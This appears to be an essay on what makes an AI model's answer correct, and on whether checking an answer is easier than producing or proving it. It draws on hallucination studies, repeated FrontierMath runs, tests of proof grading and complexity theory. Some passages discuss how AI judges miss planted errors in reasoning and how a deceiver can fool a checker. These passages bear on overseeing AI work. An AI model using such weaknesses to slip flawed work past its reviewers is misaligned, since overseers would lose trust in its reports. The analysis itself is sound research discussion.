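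Later training could teach models to withhold such guesses, but the usual tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess that is very unlikely to be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* surveyed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of its models on a test of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on the rest. The older model scores higher under the usual scoring, but about a quarter of its answers were right, compared with nearly half of the newer model's.

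The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A model then gains from answering only when its chance of being right is above *t*. At *t* = 0.5, each error loses one point, and over 100 questions the older model would score −51 and the newer one −4. This seems a clear improvement, but it addresses which answers a model should offer and doesn't settle whether a lucky answer is correct.

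In an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, as *Innovation* (2026) describes it, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. A correct and original counterexample would therefore count as a hallucination. This definition may be convenient for proving theorems about training text, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

### Eleven attempts at one problem

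The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki wrote one of the Tier 4 problems, which asks for the exact value of a sum over a family of algebraic objects. The answer is a large integer, and the official solution takes seven steps. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 became the first model to solve the problem. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* compares eleven independent runs of the model, one of which gave the right integer.

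Two of the other runs submitted zero. Three submitted estimates extrapolated from small cases, and all three were between 6.4% and 6.8% too high. The remaining five submitted programs that gave a wrong number. Every run found at least part of the first two steps, but only the successful run completed the last step, which uses a symmetry to simplify the whole calculation.

It is hard to deny that the model had the answer in the successful run. That run completed all seven steps, while guessing on this problem produced the three estimates. NDTV quotes Naskręcki describing the solution as "very nice, clean".

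On the other hand, the model called its correct output "our best guess", and it expressed similar uncertainty in the runs that failed. Someone who ran it once would probably have got a wrong answer, and even after eleven runs could not have used its stated confidence to pick out the right one. According to Naskręcki, the model was uncertain partly because it could not run its code for the required value during the session. FrontierMath accepts answers as short programs, which the graders run, so the model may never have produced the number itself. That matters little if a fast program for the digits is as good as the digits, as Aaronson's test for known primes suggests.

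Counting bits gives a fairer idea of how much the model and the answer key each contributed. Picking one 20-digit number takes about 66 bits. The eleven runs narrowed the possibilities to at most eleven candidates, and picking the right one from those takes at most about 3.5 bits, which the answer key supplied. If Naskręcki's integer has about 20 digits, the model supplied nearly all of the information, unlike the program that prints every integer.

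Whether the process was reliable depends on how we describe it, which philosophers call the generality problem. GPT-5.4 was right in one of eleven runs on this problem, in one of the six runs that submitted a program, and in the only run that completed every step. One success in eleven is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 41%, so even the first figure is only a rough guide. Dragoi and colleagues suggest counting a problem as solved only if the model's success rate reaches a stated threshold. The observed rate of 9% is below their lower threshold of 20%, so this problem would not count as solved.

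Reliability can also change quickly. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model from later in 2026, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. By then, problems that GPT-5.4 had solved once in many attempts were mostly routine.

Conversely, a model can seem to have an answer that it never prints. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse is, and drew 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a given answer was right. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Because the classifier did the ranking, one may doubt whether the model itself "knew" these answers. The information was evidently present in the model's internal activity, but it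 does not count as a correct answer because the model never gave it.

### Right answers and right reasons

A still stricter condition is that the reasons a model gives must also be right. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for answers that would fail this condition. They cut a model's chain of thought off at various points, let the model finish from there 128 times, and counted how often it reached the right answer. If the steps help produce the answer, this share should rise as more of them are kept. In some correct solutions to competition problems, it stayed near zero until the very end and then jumped, and the researchers found that the model had nearly always guessed in these cases. In one case, a model wrote that its answer, 80, did not follow from its working. Such late jumps appeared in 20% of the correct solutions from the smallest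 older model tested, but in none from the largest of the newer reasoning models.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) turns the condition into a score, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the final answer are right. An AI judge decides whether the chain is right, but such judges can miss errors. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions and left the final answer alone. Three judges had accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals, and they accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered versions. Their acceptance rates also hardly changed when the researchers deleted the last quarter of the reasoning, which is harder to excuse as a misprint than one wrong number.

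Good reasons do not guarantee a correct answer either. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) reports 31 logic problems on which Claude Sonnet 4 got every step right but then stated the wrong answer.

An answer can be correct without being supported by the right reasons. A calculator gives no reasons, yet its answers are correct. Likewise, a model that gives the right answer with a faulty proof has still answered the question, although it has not proved anything.

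### Is a lucky answer correct?

People who think a true answer is correct as long as the model has committed to it can point to ordinary speech. We call a guess lucky because it was right. A quiz contestant who guesses that the capital of Australia is Canberra gets the point, and nobody asks how she arrived at it. They can also say that the facts determine whether an answer is correct, and that graders only try to track those facts. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some answers previously marked wrong may have been correct all along.

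The opposing view is that an output nobody could rely on does not answer the question, because people ask questions to get answers they can use. Suppose a man wants to know how many coins are in the jar in Leeds, and a model prints "212". Even if there are 212 coins, the output doesn't help him, because he would have had just as much reason to believe "187". He could use the answer only after someone had counted the coins, and then he would no longer need the model.

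That is a good reason not to believe a lucky answer, but a poor reason to call it incorrect. If correctness required a reliable process, the integer from GPT-5.4's successful run would not have been a correct answer in March, but the same integer would be correct a few months later if it came from a more reliable model. It is simpler to call both answers correct and say that only the later model gave people much reason to trust its answer. A true answer is therefore correct if the model has committed to it, however the model reached it.

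Requiring reliability makes it much harder for a correct answer to be one that nobody could have known. Suppose a model predicted Saturday's winning lottery numbers on a hundred Fridays in a row. People would stop putting it down to luck, and on the next Friday they could learn Saturday's numbers by asking the model. A reliable answer can be unknowable only if nobody can tell that the process behind it is reliable. That could happen with Caesar's hairs, since nobody has ancient hair counts to test a model on.

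## Whether an answer is harder to produce, to check or to prove

A lucky answer takes almost no effort to produce, which suggests that producing an answer is easiest, checking it is harder, and proving it is hardest. Anyone asked to multiply two large numbers can write down a twelve-digit number. Finding out whether it is right takes some work, and a proof has to exclude every possibility of error.

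Many computer scientists think an answer is harder to produce than to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay about AI training, gives the example of a Sudoku. Solving one takes a long time because the solver has to try many candidates, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. Answers to the hard problems in NP also seem easier to check than to produce.

The two rankings mostly compare different tasks. "Producing an answer" can mean writing down any candidate, which is always easy, or finding the right one by a method that works every time, which may be impossible. It can also mean constructing an example of one's own choice with a given property, such as a program that halts. Checking also varies, because the checker may have only the answer or may also have a certificate.

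### Multiplying

To work out 167,383 × 426,397 by hand, a person multiplies 167,383 by each digit of 426,397, puts the right number of zeros on the end of each result, and adds the results together. The six results are 1,171,681; 15,064,470; 50,214,900; 1,004,298,000; 3,347,660,000; and 66,953,200,000. Their sum is 71,371,609,051. This takes 36 single-digit multiplications and a lot of carrying, and any step can go wrong.

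An old test called casting out nines is much quicker. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The digits of 167,383 add up to 28, which leaves 1, and those of 426,397 add up to 31, which leaves 4, so the product must leave 1 × 4 = 4. The digits of 71,371,609,051 add up to 40, which also leaves 4, so the answer passes.

About one random wrong answer in nine would also pass. So would the right answer with any two digits swapped, such as 71,371,609,501. A similar test with 11 alternately adds and subtracts the digits. It catches that swap, and only about one random wrong answer in 99 passes both tests. But someone who knows which tests the checker will use can easily beat them, for example by adding 99 to the right answer, which gives 71,371,609,150.

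The checker can prevent this by choosing the divisor at random after seeing the answer. Suppose it picks one of the 143 three-digit primes. A wrong answer passes only if that prime divides the difference between the wrong answer and the right one. If both answers have at most twelve digits, no more than five three-digit primes can divide the difference, because the product of the six smallest is more than a trillion. So any wrong answer, even one chosen to fool the checker, has at most a 5 in 143 chance of passing, or about 3.5%. Its chance of passing four independent rounds is at most about 1 in 670,000.

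The checker can thus become nearly certain of the product without working it out, but this does not prove the answer is right. Proving it takes a full calculation without mistakes, and so does producing it reliably. For multiplication, then, checking an answer to a high standard can be easier than producing it, while producing it reliably is about as hard as proving it.

### Factoring

Someone who starts with the primes 13 and 17 can write "30 is the sum of the prime factors of 221" after one addition and one multiplication. To check it, a reader who sees only the sentence has to find the factors, perhaps by trying 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 in turn. With two 1,000-digit primes, checking becomes practically impossible, because even the record factorings as of 2026 were of numbers with fewer than 300 digits.

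The writer can remove the difficulty by adding "namely 13 and 17". The reader then multiplies the two numbers and checks that both are prime. The second check matters because the numbers given may not be prime. In the multiplication example, 167,383 × 426,397, the first number is itself 59 × 2,837, so the product has at least three prime factors.

This second step can take a lot of computation for large primes, but a certificate helps here too. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* mentions one kind, the Pratt certificate. For 17, it consists of the number 3 and the factors of 16. The remainder is 1 when 3¹⁶ is divided by 17 but not when 3⁸ is, which is possible only if 17 is prime.

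A calculation can also prove that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. If *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2²²⁰ by 221 leaves 16, so 221 is not prime. This calculation doesn't reveal the factors 13 and 17. Computers can do it for numbers with thousands of digits, but it doesn't show how many prime factors a number has. Nobody knows a faster way to decide whether a large number without small factors has exactly two prime factors than to find them.

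So the difficulty of working with a product of two primes depends on the task. Multiplying the primes is easy, and so is checking them once somebody supplies them. It is hard to recover the primes from the product, or to recognise that a number is a product of two primes without being given them.

### Counting

Suppose a model answers "4" when someone asks how many times the letter "e" occurs in "nevertheless". To check this, the reader counts again. It helps a little if the model also points to the second, fourth, eighth and tenth letters, since these show that there are at least four. But the reader still has to look at the other eight letters to rule out a fifth. Checking the answer takes about as little work as producing it.

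The eight queens puzzle has a larger gap between showing "at least" and showing "exactly". The puzzle is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. One solution places the queens in rows 1 to 8 in columns 1, 5, 8, 6, 3, 7, 2 and 4. No column repeats. Two queens share a diagonal exactly when their row and column numbers have the same sum or the same difference. The sums are 2, 7, 11, 10, 8, 13, 9 and 12, and the differences, row minus column, are 0, −3, −5, −2, 2, −1, 5 and 4. No number repeats within either list, so the solution is correct.

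The claim that there are exactly 92 solutions is also true, but it takes much more work to check. A list of 92 different solutions proves only that there are at least that many. There are 40,320 ways to put one queen in each row and each column, so someone has to rule out the other 40,228. A computer does this in a moment. A person can shorten the job by abandoning an arrangement as soon as two queens attack each other, and by treating rotations and reflections as one case, which reduces the 92 solutions to 12.

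The difference grows with the board. On a board of 1,000 by 1,000, one solution puts the queens in the first 500 rows in columns 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, and the rest in columns 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 999. Anyone can write that solution down without searching, but nobody knows how many solutions the board has. A board of 27 by 27 already has about 235 quadrillion.

Claims that something is impossible raise the same difficulty, since no single example can confirm them. Dean and Naibo discuss a 2016 computer proof about colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. A single colouring is enough to show that this can be done for the numbers from 1 to 7,824. The proof that it cannot be done for the numbers from 1 to 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes.

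The length of an exhaustive search is a poor guide to the length of the shortest proof, because occasionally a good idea replaces the whole search. Suppose two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the question is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the rest. There are far too many arrangements to try by hand. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board.

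Counting solutions can also be much harder than finding one. A logical formula with 50 true-or-false variables has about 1.1 quadrillion possible combinations of values, and a computer can quickly check whether any given one makes the formula true. A solver looking for one solution can stop at the first it finds, but a count has to include every solution. Anyone who knows the count also knows whether a solution exists, so counting is at least as hard as deciding that.

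Counting the solutions to a problem can be hard even when finding one is easy. Suppose a firm wants to give each worker a different job that they can do. A fast algorithm finds such an assignment whenever one exists. But Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the assignments is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Nobody knows a short certificate that would let a reader check such a count, although a powerful prover could convince a weak checker that the count is right by answering a series of questions.

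### How far apart checking and producing can be

When a question has exactly one right answer, there is a limit to how far the two can differ. Anyone with a method that always produces the right answer can check a candidate by working out the answer and comparing. Conversely, anyone with a method that always checks correctly can produce the answer by trying candidates until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training models to do creative work, makes the second point and concludes that the gap between checking and producing lies in the cost of search. If there are *N* possible answers, then

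cost of checking ≤ cost of producing + cost of comparing,

cost of producing ≤ *N* × cost of checking.

The first line means that checking a bare answer is never much harder than producing it reliably. The second means that producing an answer can be far harder than checking it only if there are a great many candidates. A yes-or-no question has two, so producing the answer is hardly any harder than checking it. Anyone who can tell whether "yes" is right has answered the question, so a bare "yes" or "no" from a model saves the reader little work.

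In chess, checking that a move wins by force is about as hard as finding one that does. The checker has to show that White has an answer to every reply, at every later turn, which amounts to solving the position that the move leads to. Since there are usually only a few dozen legal moves, anyone who could check a move could find any winning move by checking them all. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare lists chess, checkers and Go, when generalized to boards of any size, as EXPTIME-complete. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time, though they have not proved that P and NP differ.

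Both bounds apply only to methods that work every time, so they don't apply to a guess about Caesar's hairs. The first ranking is right in the sense that writing down a true answer can be arbitrarily easier than checking it, but only if the method doesn't have to be reliable.

The table compares the tasks. Its second column covers methods that work every time, and its third covers checking an answer without a certificate.

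| Task | Producing a right answer | Checking the bare answer | What helps a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two given six-digit numbers | About ten minutes by hand | The same again, or quick tests that miss a few errors | The written working |
| Make a large number with exactly two prime factors | Easy | No fast method known | The two primes |
| Find the two prime factors of a given large number | No fast method known on ordinary computers | Easy | Certificates that the factors are prime |
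| Count a letter in a word | Easy | Count again | Marked letters, but only for "at least" |
| Place eight queens | Easy | Easy | Nothing needed |
| Count all placements of eight queens | An exhaustive search or argument | The same | A shorter exhaustive argument |
| Count the solutions of a large logical formula | No fast method known | No fast method known | An exchange with a powerful prover |
| Find a winning chess move on a board of any size | Exponential time in the worst case | Exponential time in the worst case | No short certificate known in general |
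| Write a program that halts | Easy | No method works for every program | The number of steps, if it is small enough |
| Say whether Caesar had an even number of hairs | Impossible today | Impossible today | Nothing that survives |

How hard an answer is to prove, compared with producing or checking it, depends on the question. In the queens puzzle, one solution proves that the puzzle is solvable, but proving the total number of solutions requires an argument that covers every arrangement. No amount of effort could prove how many hairs Caesar had.

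### Is checking easier in general?

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that people who have spent a long time on P and NP wrongly conclude that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. NP is limited to problems whose solutions are easy to check, so a difference between P and NP would show only that checking is easier among those problems.

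Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one that prints a word and stops will do, but Turing's theorem shows that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program halts. One commenter thought products of two primes were a better example, because they are easy to make and very hard to recognise. Another suggested scrambling a prime number with a cryptographic function. Whoever scrambled it would know that the result came from a prime, but anyone else would find this very hard to determine.

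The first reply in the discussion is that such cases are borderline and a checker can avoid them. Suppose someone wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy, but deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments and a definition of "tall". Nobody concludes from this that piles of sand are harder to check than to make. The checker can ask for a taller pile, just as someone checking an obscure program can ask for one that obviously halts.

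A defender of the post answered that this works less well against someone trying to deceive the checker. Such a person will look for cases that seem obvious but aren't, and the checker has to be right about every case that might arise. On this view, reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If missing one carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The other side replied that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either.

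They also disagreed about software. Writing a secure program is easier than verifying that someone else's program is secure. But a specific weakness is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, if necessary by attacking the program. The commenter who made this point had looked at entries in a contest for writing innocent-looking programs with hidden flaws, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the flaws once shown them. Another commenter objected that fixing one reported flaw after another never shows that none are left. This is the same problem as with the queens, because the absence of flaws is a claim about the whole program and can't be confirmed by a single example, as a flaw can.

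Asking for a clearer case helps only when any object with the property will do. Someone who wants to know whether the 215-state Turing machine halts can't accept a simpler machine instead, and a historian with a question about Caesar can't substitute another person. Questions whose answers nobody could have known are usually about a particular object.

Another reply concerns what counts as a proof. Suppose a system of proofs *S*₁ and an algorithm *A* that, given any case *x*, finds an *S*₁-proof if there is one and otherwise prints "nope". Now define a second system, *S*₂, in which every proof is an empty string. To check the empty proof for *x*, the checker runs *A* on *x* and accepts if *A* finds an *S*₁-proof. Then

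cost of checking in *S*₂ ≤ cost of producing in *S*₁.

If we can choose any proof system, checking an answer is never harder than producing it. The commenter adds that this part is trivial, because it only restates that every problem in P is also in NP. The nontrivial part is the belief that some problems have answers that are easy to check in at least one system but hard to produce in all of them.

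This argument is correct, but it does not refute Wentworth. It takes "producing" to mean settling whatever case *x* somebody supplies, whereas Wentworth's programmer chooses the case. The construction also needs an algorithm *A* that always finishes, and none exists for halting. The argument applies the first of the two bounds above to proofs, since anyone who can work out the answer can use the same method to check it.

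Other commenters complained that Wentworth's programmer hands over a program without giving any reason to think it halts. The programmer must have had a reason, and if the reason comes with the program, checking becomes easy. The programmer could, for example, supply the number of steps the program takes to halt. Given that number, a computer can confirm in well under a second that the record-holding five-state busy beaver machine halts. But the six-state record-holder takes far too many steps to run, so a checker would need a proof about its behaviour instead.

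Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which attributes the slogan "verification is easier than generation" to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Wentworth guesses that Christiano really holds the stronger view that checking is generally easy. The difference matters in chess, for example, where finding a winning move and checking one are both very hard, so a small advantage for the checker would be of little use. Both men care about the dispute because people who want to delegate work to AI systems need a way to tell whether the work is good.

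A comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* separates hard questions from vague ones. Counting the solutions of a formula is hard, but the method is simple to state: try every combination and count those that work. Choosing the best fridge according to one's own long-term values is vague, because it is unclear exactly what a checker should compute. If so, an answer can be difficult to check in a way that no amount of calculation would fix.

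### What models do better

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish gaps in calculation, an idea that goes back to the distinction between P and NP, from gaps in factual recall and gaps in taste. A reader may recognise a name without being able to recall it, or recognise great prose without being able to write any. A gap in recall does not depend on how much calculation a problem requires.

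To study it, they invented 150 facts, such as "Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari", and trained eight small and medium-sized models on ten paraphrases of each. During training, they asked each model to name the cure, to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and to reject a wrong candidate. Every model got better at checking answers before it got better at producing them. When they then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers fell sharply, while the ability to check them declined more slowly.

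They also replaced some of the answers partway through training. The models soon produced the new answers and stopped producing the old ones, but when asked to check, they accepted both. Nothing in the training text stated that the old answers were now wrong. A model may therefore accept a statement mainly because it has seen it before.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 with low reasoning effort produced the right score half the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob remember different scores and Alice is right. If they asked the model about each score, it would accept only Alice's in about 70% of cases and only Bob's in 2.4%. Otherwise, it would accept both or neither.

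The raw percentages overstate the gap, because random guessing would get half the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the scores. GPT 5.4 averaged 84% on the yes-or-no questions. If it recognised some of the games and guessed on the rest, it would have recognised 68% of them, compared with the 50% of scores it could produce. That is a gap of 18 percentage points, about half the raw gap of 34.

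*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a theoretical reason to expect checking an answer to be easier than producing one. A model that assigns probabilities to sentences can also check them, by accepting every sentence whose probability is above some threshold. The paper shows that after the first stage of training, the model's error rate in producing sentences is at least roughly twice its error rate in checking them this way. Intuitively, producing a valid sentence involves implicitly rejecting many invalid ones.

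Models are worse at listing all the items that fit a rule than at judging items one at a time, just as finding the total for the queens is harder than finding one placement. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked them either to judge each word separately or to list all those that fit. The score, which has a maximum of 1, penalises both wrong inclusions and omissions. As the models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

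The models evidently understood the rules, since they scored about 0.99 when asked to write the rule as a program. Letting a stronger model, GPT-5.1, reason first reduced its gap from 0.26 to 0.01. So this gap comes largely from making models answer at once, at least where a simple rule exists. A more persistent problem appeared when models reviewed finished lists. They were six to seven times as likely to notice a wrong word the researchers had added as a word the researchers had left out. A reviewer can see a wrong word on the page but has to work out what belongs on the list to notice a missing one.

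*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest set of human judgements of mathematical proofs. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, graded 5,062 proofs by six models for 1,010 problems. On one group of problems with a definite final answer, the researchers compared how often models got the answer with how often they also gave a valid proof. Requiring the proof lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. A correct proof accompanied 59.5% of o3's answers.

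In 2025, a model could be quite good at reaching right answers and much worse at proving them, as the first ranking predicts. The difference between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that this gap depended on how developers had trained a model as well as on the problems. The models stated that they could not solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

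Dekoninck and colleagues then asked models to judge proofs. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when the researchers took the majority of five attempts. Two human judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both graded. If their errors were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, because 0.95² + 0.05² is about 0.904. Only 36% of the proofs in the models' test were correct, so a program that rejected every proof would score 64%, better than GPT-4.1's 61.4%.

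Most of the models were worse at judging their own proofs than those of other models. For example, o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of the other three models'. Even so, imperfect checking can improve what a model produces. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems, then compared them in pairs to choose a winner, which raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 47%. This method is a practical version of turning a checker into a producer, although a checker that makes mistakes can only make a right answer more likely, not guarantee one.

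Newer models still do not check ordinary written proofs reliably. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. They averaged each model's accuracy on correct proofs with its accuracy on flawed ones, so that accepting or rejecting everything would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76.6% for a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On an equal mix of correct and flawed proofs, even the best score means about one wrong verdict in eight, which is a lot if each proof matters.

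The smaller models mostly erred by accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes they repeated a faulty step and approved it, or invented a missing argument and credited the proof with it. Naik and colleagues got better results by asking for twelve judgements with differently worded instructions and accepting a proof only if at least eight were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%. The small model seems to have had much of the necessary ability already, but a single general request did not bring it out.

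Deliberate errors are a tougher test. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted subtle mistakes in them, each meant to lose a certain number of marks out of seven. Two experts graded the 48 altered solutions and came within one mark of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and none of the 20 models agreed with the human grades as closely. But the experts gave exactly the same mark only 58% of the time, so part of the difficulty is deciding how many marks to deduct for a mistake rather than finding it.

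## Whether a model can say more than its training text contains

A model that multiplies two numbers or writes a proof works from text that people wrote. Some sceptics conclude that it can only give people back what they already had. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model's output depends only on its training text, the prompt and random draws.
2. Processing a text cannot add information about the world to it.
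3. People already had the training text and the prompt.

One argument holds that a model trained on human writing can't get anything right that was beyond people. Lucky guesses are an exception, because a model that prints "212" may be right about the number of coins in a jar in Leeds even though no text mentions them. The argument is more interesting as a claim about answers that a model gets right for some better reason than luck.

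### What goes into an output

The list of inputs is incomplete even for a model without tools. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that developers also use fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and human feedback. A sceptic can fairly easily add both to the list, since people wrote the examples and gave the feedback.

Training that a program grades is harder to reconcile with the sceptic's argument. A proof checker can reward a model for a valid proof that no person has ever seen. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is an extreme case, although it is not a language model. It was given the rules of chess but no human games, and it became better than any human player by playing against itself. The sceptic can still say that everything AlphaZero found follows from the rules, which people had. But Finzi, Qiu and colleagues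 (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, think a theory is clearly missing something if it implies that AlphaZero learned next to nothing. They trace the mistake to the premise about processing.

### What processing cannot add

That premise has a theorem behind it, the data processing inequality. Let *W* be some fact about the world, *X* the text and *Y* the output, and suppose that *W* can affect *Y* only through *X*. Then

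I(*Y*; *W*) ≤ I(*X*; *W*).

Here I(*X*; *W*), the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which reading *X* narrows down *W*. The proof splits what *X* and *Y* together reveal about *W* in two ways:

I(*X*; *W*) + I(*Y*; *W* | *X*) = I(*Y*; *W*) + I(*X*; *W* | *Y*).

The vertical bar means "given". Someone who has read *X* learns nothing more about *W* from *Y*, so I(*Y*; *W* | *X*) is zero. Since I(*X*; *W* | *Y*) cannot be negative, the inequality follows.

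Suppose the jar in Leeds holds between 1 and 256 coins, with every number equally likely. Identifying the right number takes 8 bits. If the only information in the text about the jar is whether it holds more than 128 coins, the text supplies 1 bit. No program working from that text can have better than a 1 in 128 chance of naming the right number. Random draws don't improve the odds, because they are unrelated to the number of coins in the jar.

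The sceptics are right that a model can only guess at facts that left no trace in any text. The theorem limits how often such guesses succeed.

In mathematics, however, an answer can be new to people without adding information in the theorem's sense. In information theory, the product of two given numbers contains no information beyond the numbers, because they determine it. But a model that multiplies the numbers in its prompt can still give people an answer that nobody had worked out. I think this reply is decisive wherever the answer follows from the available text.

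There is also a version of the limit that measures information by the length of programs. If K(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*, and *f* is some way of processing *x*, then

K(*f*(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + K(*f*) + *c*,

where *c* is a constant. A few lines of code can print a trillion digits of π. By this measure the digits contain hardly more information than the code, but nobody can tell what the trillionth digit is by reading the code.

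Finzi and colleagues trace both results to the assumption that whoever receives the information has unlimited computing power. One of their examples is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short key into a much longer string that no reasonably fast program can tell from random digits. (Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but cryptographers rely on programs that seem to be examples.) Someone with unlimited computing power could try every key and find that the string contains no more information than the key does, but anyone with limited computing power has to treat nearly every digit as new.

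Random-looking digits are not much use as answers, so Finzi and colleagues also looked for computations that create something to learn. They took rows of 64 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and applied a fixed rule 48 times. At each step, the rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computation and learned a good deal of structure. These are toy systems, and each rule fits on one line, but only rule 54 produced data that the models could keep learning from.

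### Knowing everything that follows

If people already know whatever a model can compute from their texts, they are logically omniscient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* defines logical omniscience as an ideal on which anyone who knows a set of statements also knows everything that follows from them. Standard logics of knowledge imply this because they treat a person as knowing whatever is true in every situation compatible with their information. Whatever follows from what they know is also true in all those situations, however long it would take to derive.

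Nobody knows everything that follows from what they know, and Jaakko Hintikka recognised this problem in the 1962 book where he developed the logic of knowledge. Someone can know *p* but not *q*, even if *q* follows from *p*, because they may not see that it does. Hintikka later proposed adding "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions that the person has not noticed. For example, someone who has not done the multiplication may regard it as possible that 43 × 37 is 1,581. Another remedy separates implicit knowledge, which includes everything that follows from what a person knows, from explicit knowledge, which also requires awareness of the statement. The sceptical argument shows at most that people implicitly knew a model's answers.

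Alan Turing made much the same point about machines in the passage that opens Aaronson's essay. He thought that people who believe machines can never surprise us assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact.

Aaronson also discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, for instance by computing 40² − 3². Far fewer can quickly name the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson suggests that what we call knowing an answer is often knowing how to get it, by a method that handles a family of similar questions in a reasonable time. People have such a method for multiplying but not for factoring.

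One difficulty with this suggestion is that the same question belongs to many families. People generally find it hard to tell whether a large number is prime, but anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in 0 can say at once that it isn't. Aaronson does not claim to have a complete account of knowledge, and I doubt the present question needs one.

A sceptic's claim that people *could* have worked out whatever a model works out depends on what "could" means. If it means only that the answer followed from what they had, the claim is equally true of Fermat's Last Theorem and every other provable statement, for anyone who had accepted suitable axioms, and has nothing to do with language models. If it means that people could have found the answer in the time they had, then having the text is not enough, because they also needed a fast enough method. Pencil and paper are fast enough to multiply two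 six-digit numbers, but for other questions somebody has to show that such a method was available.

### How a model adds

This reply applies to language models only if they compute answers rather than reproduce them from their training text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", components that often respond to a recognisable pattern, and traced which features influenced which others.

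Researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One led from features for "about 36" and "about 60" to a feature for sums near 92. The other led from features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. Like many people, it had memorised the table for adding single digits, but it did not use the method that schools teach.

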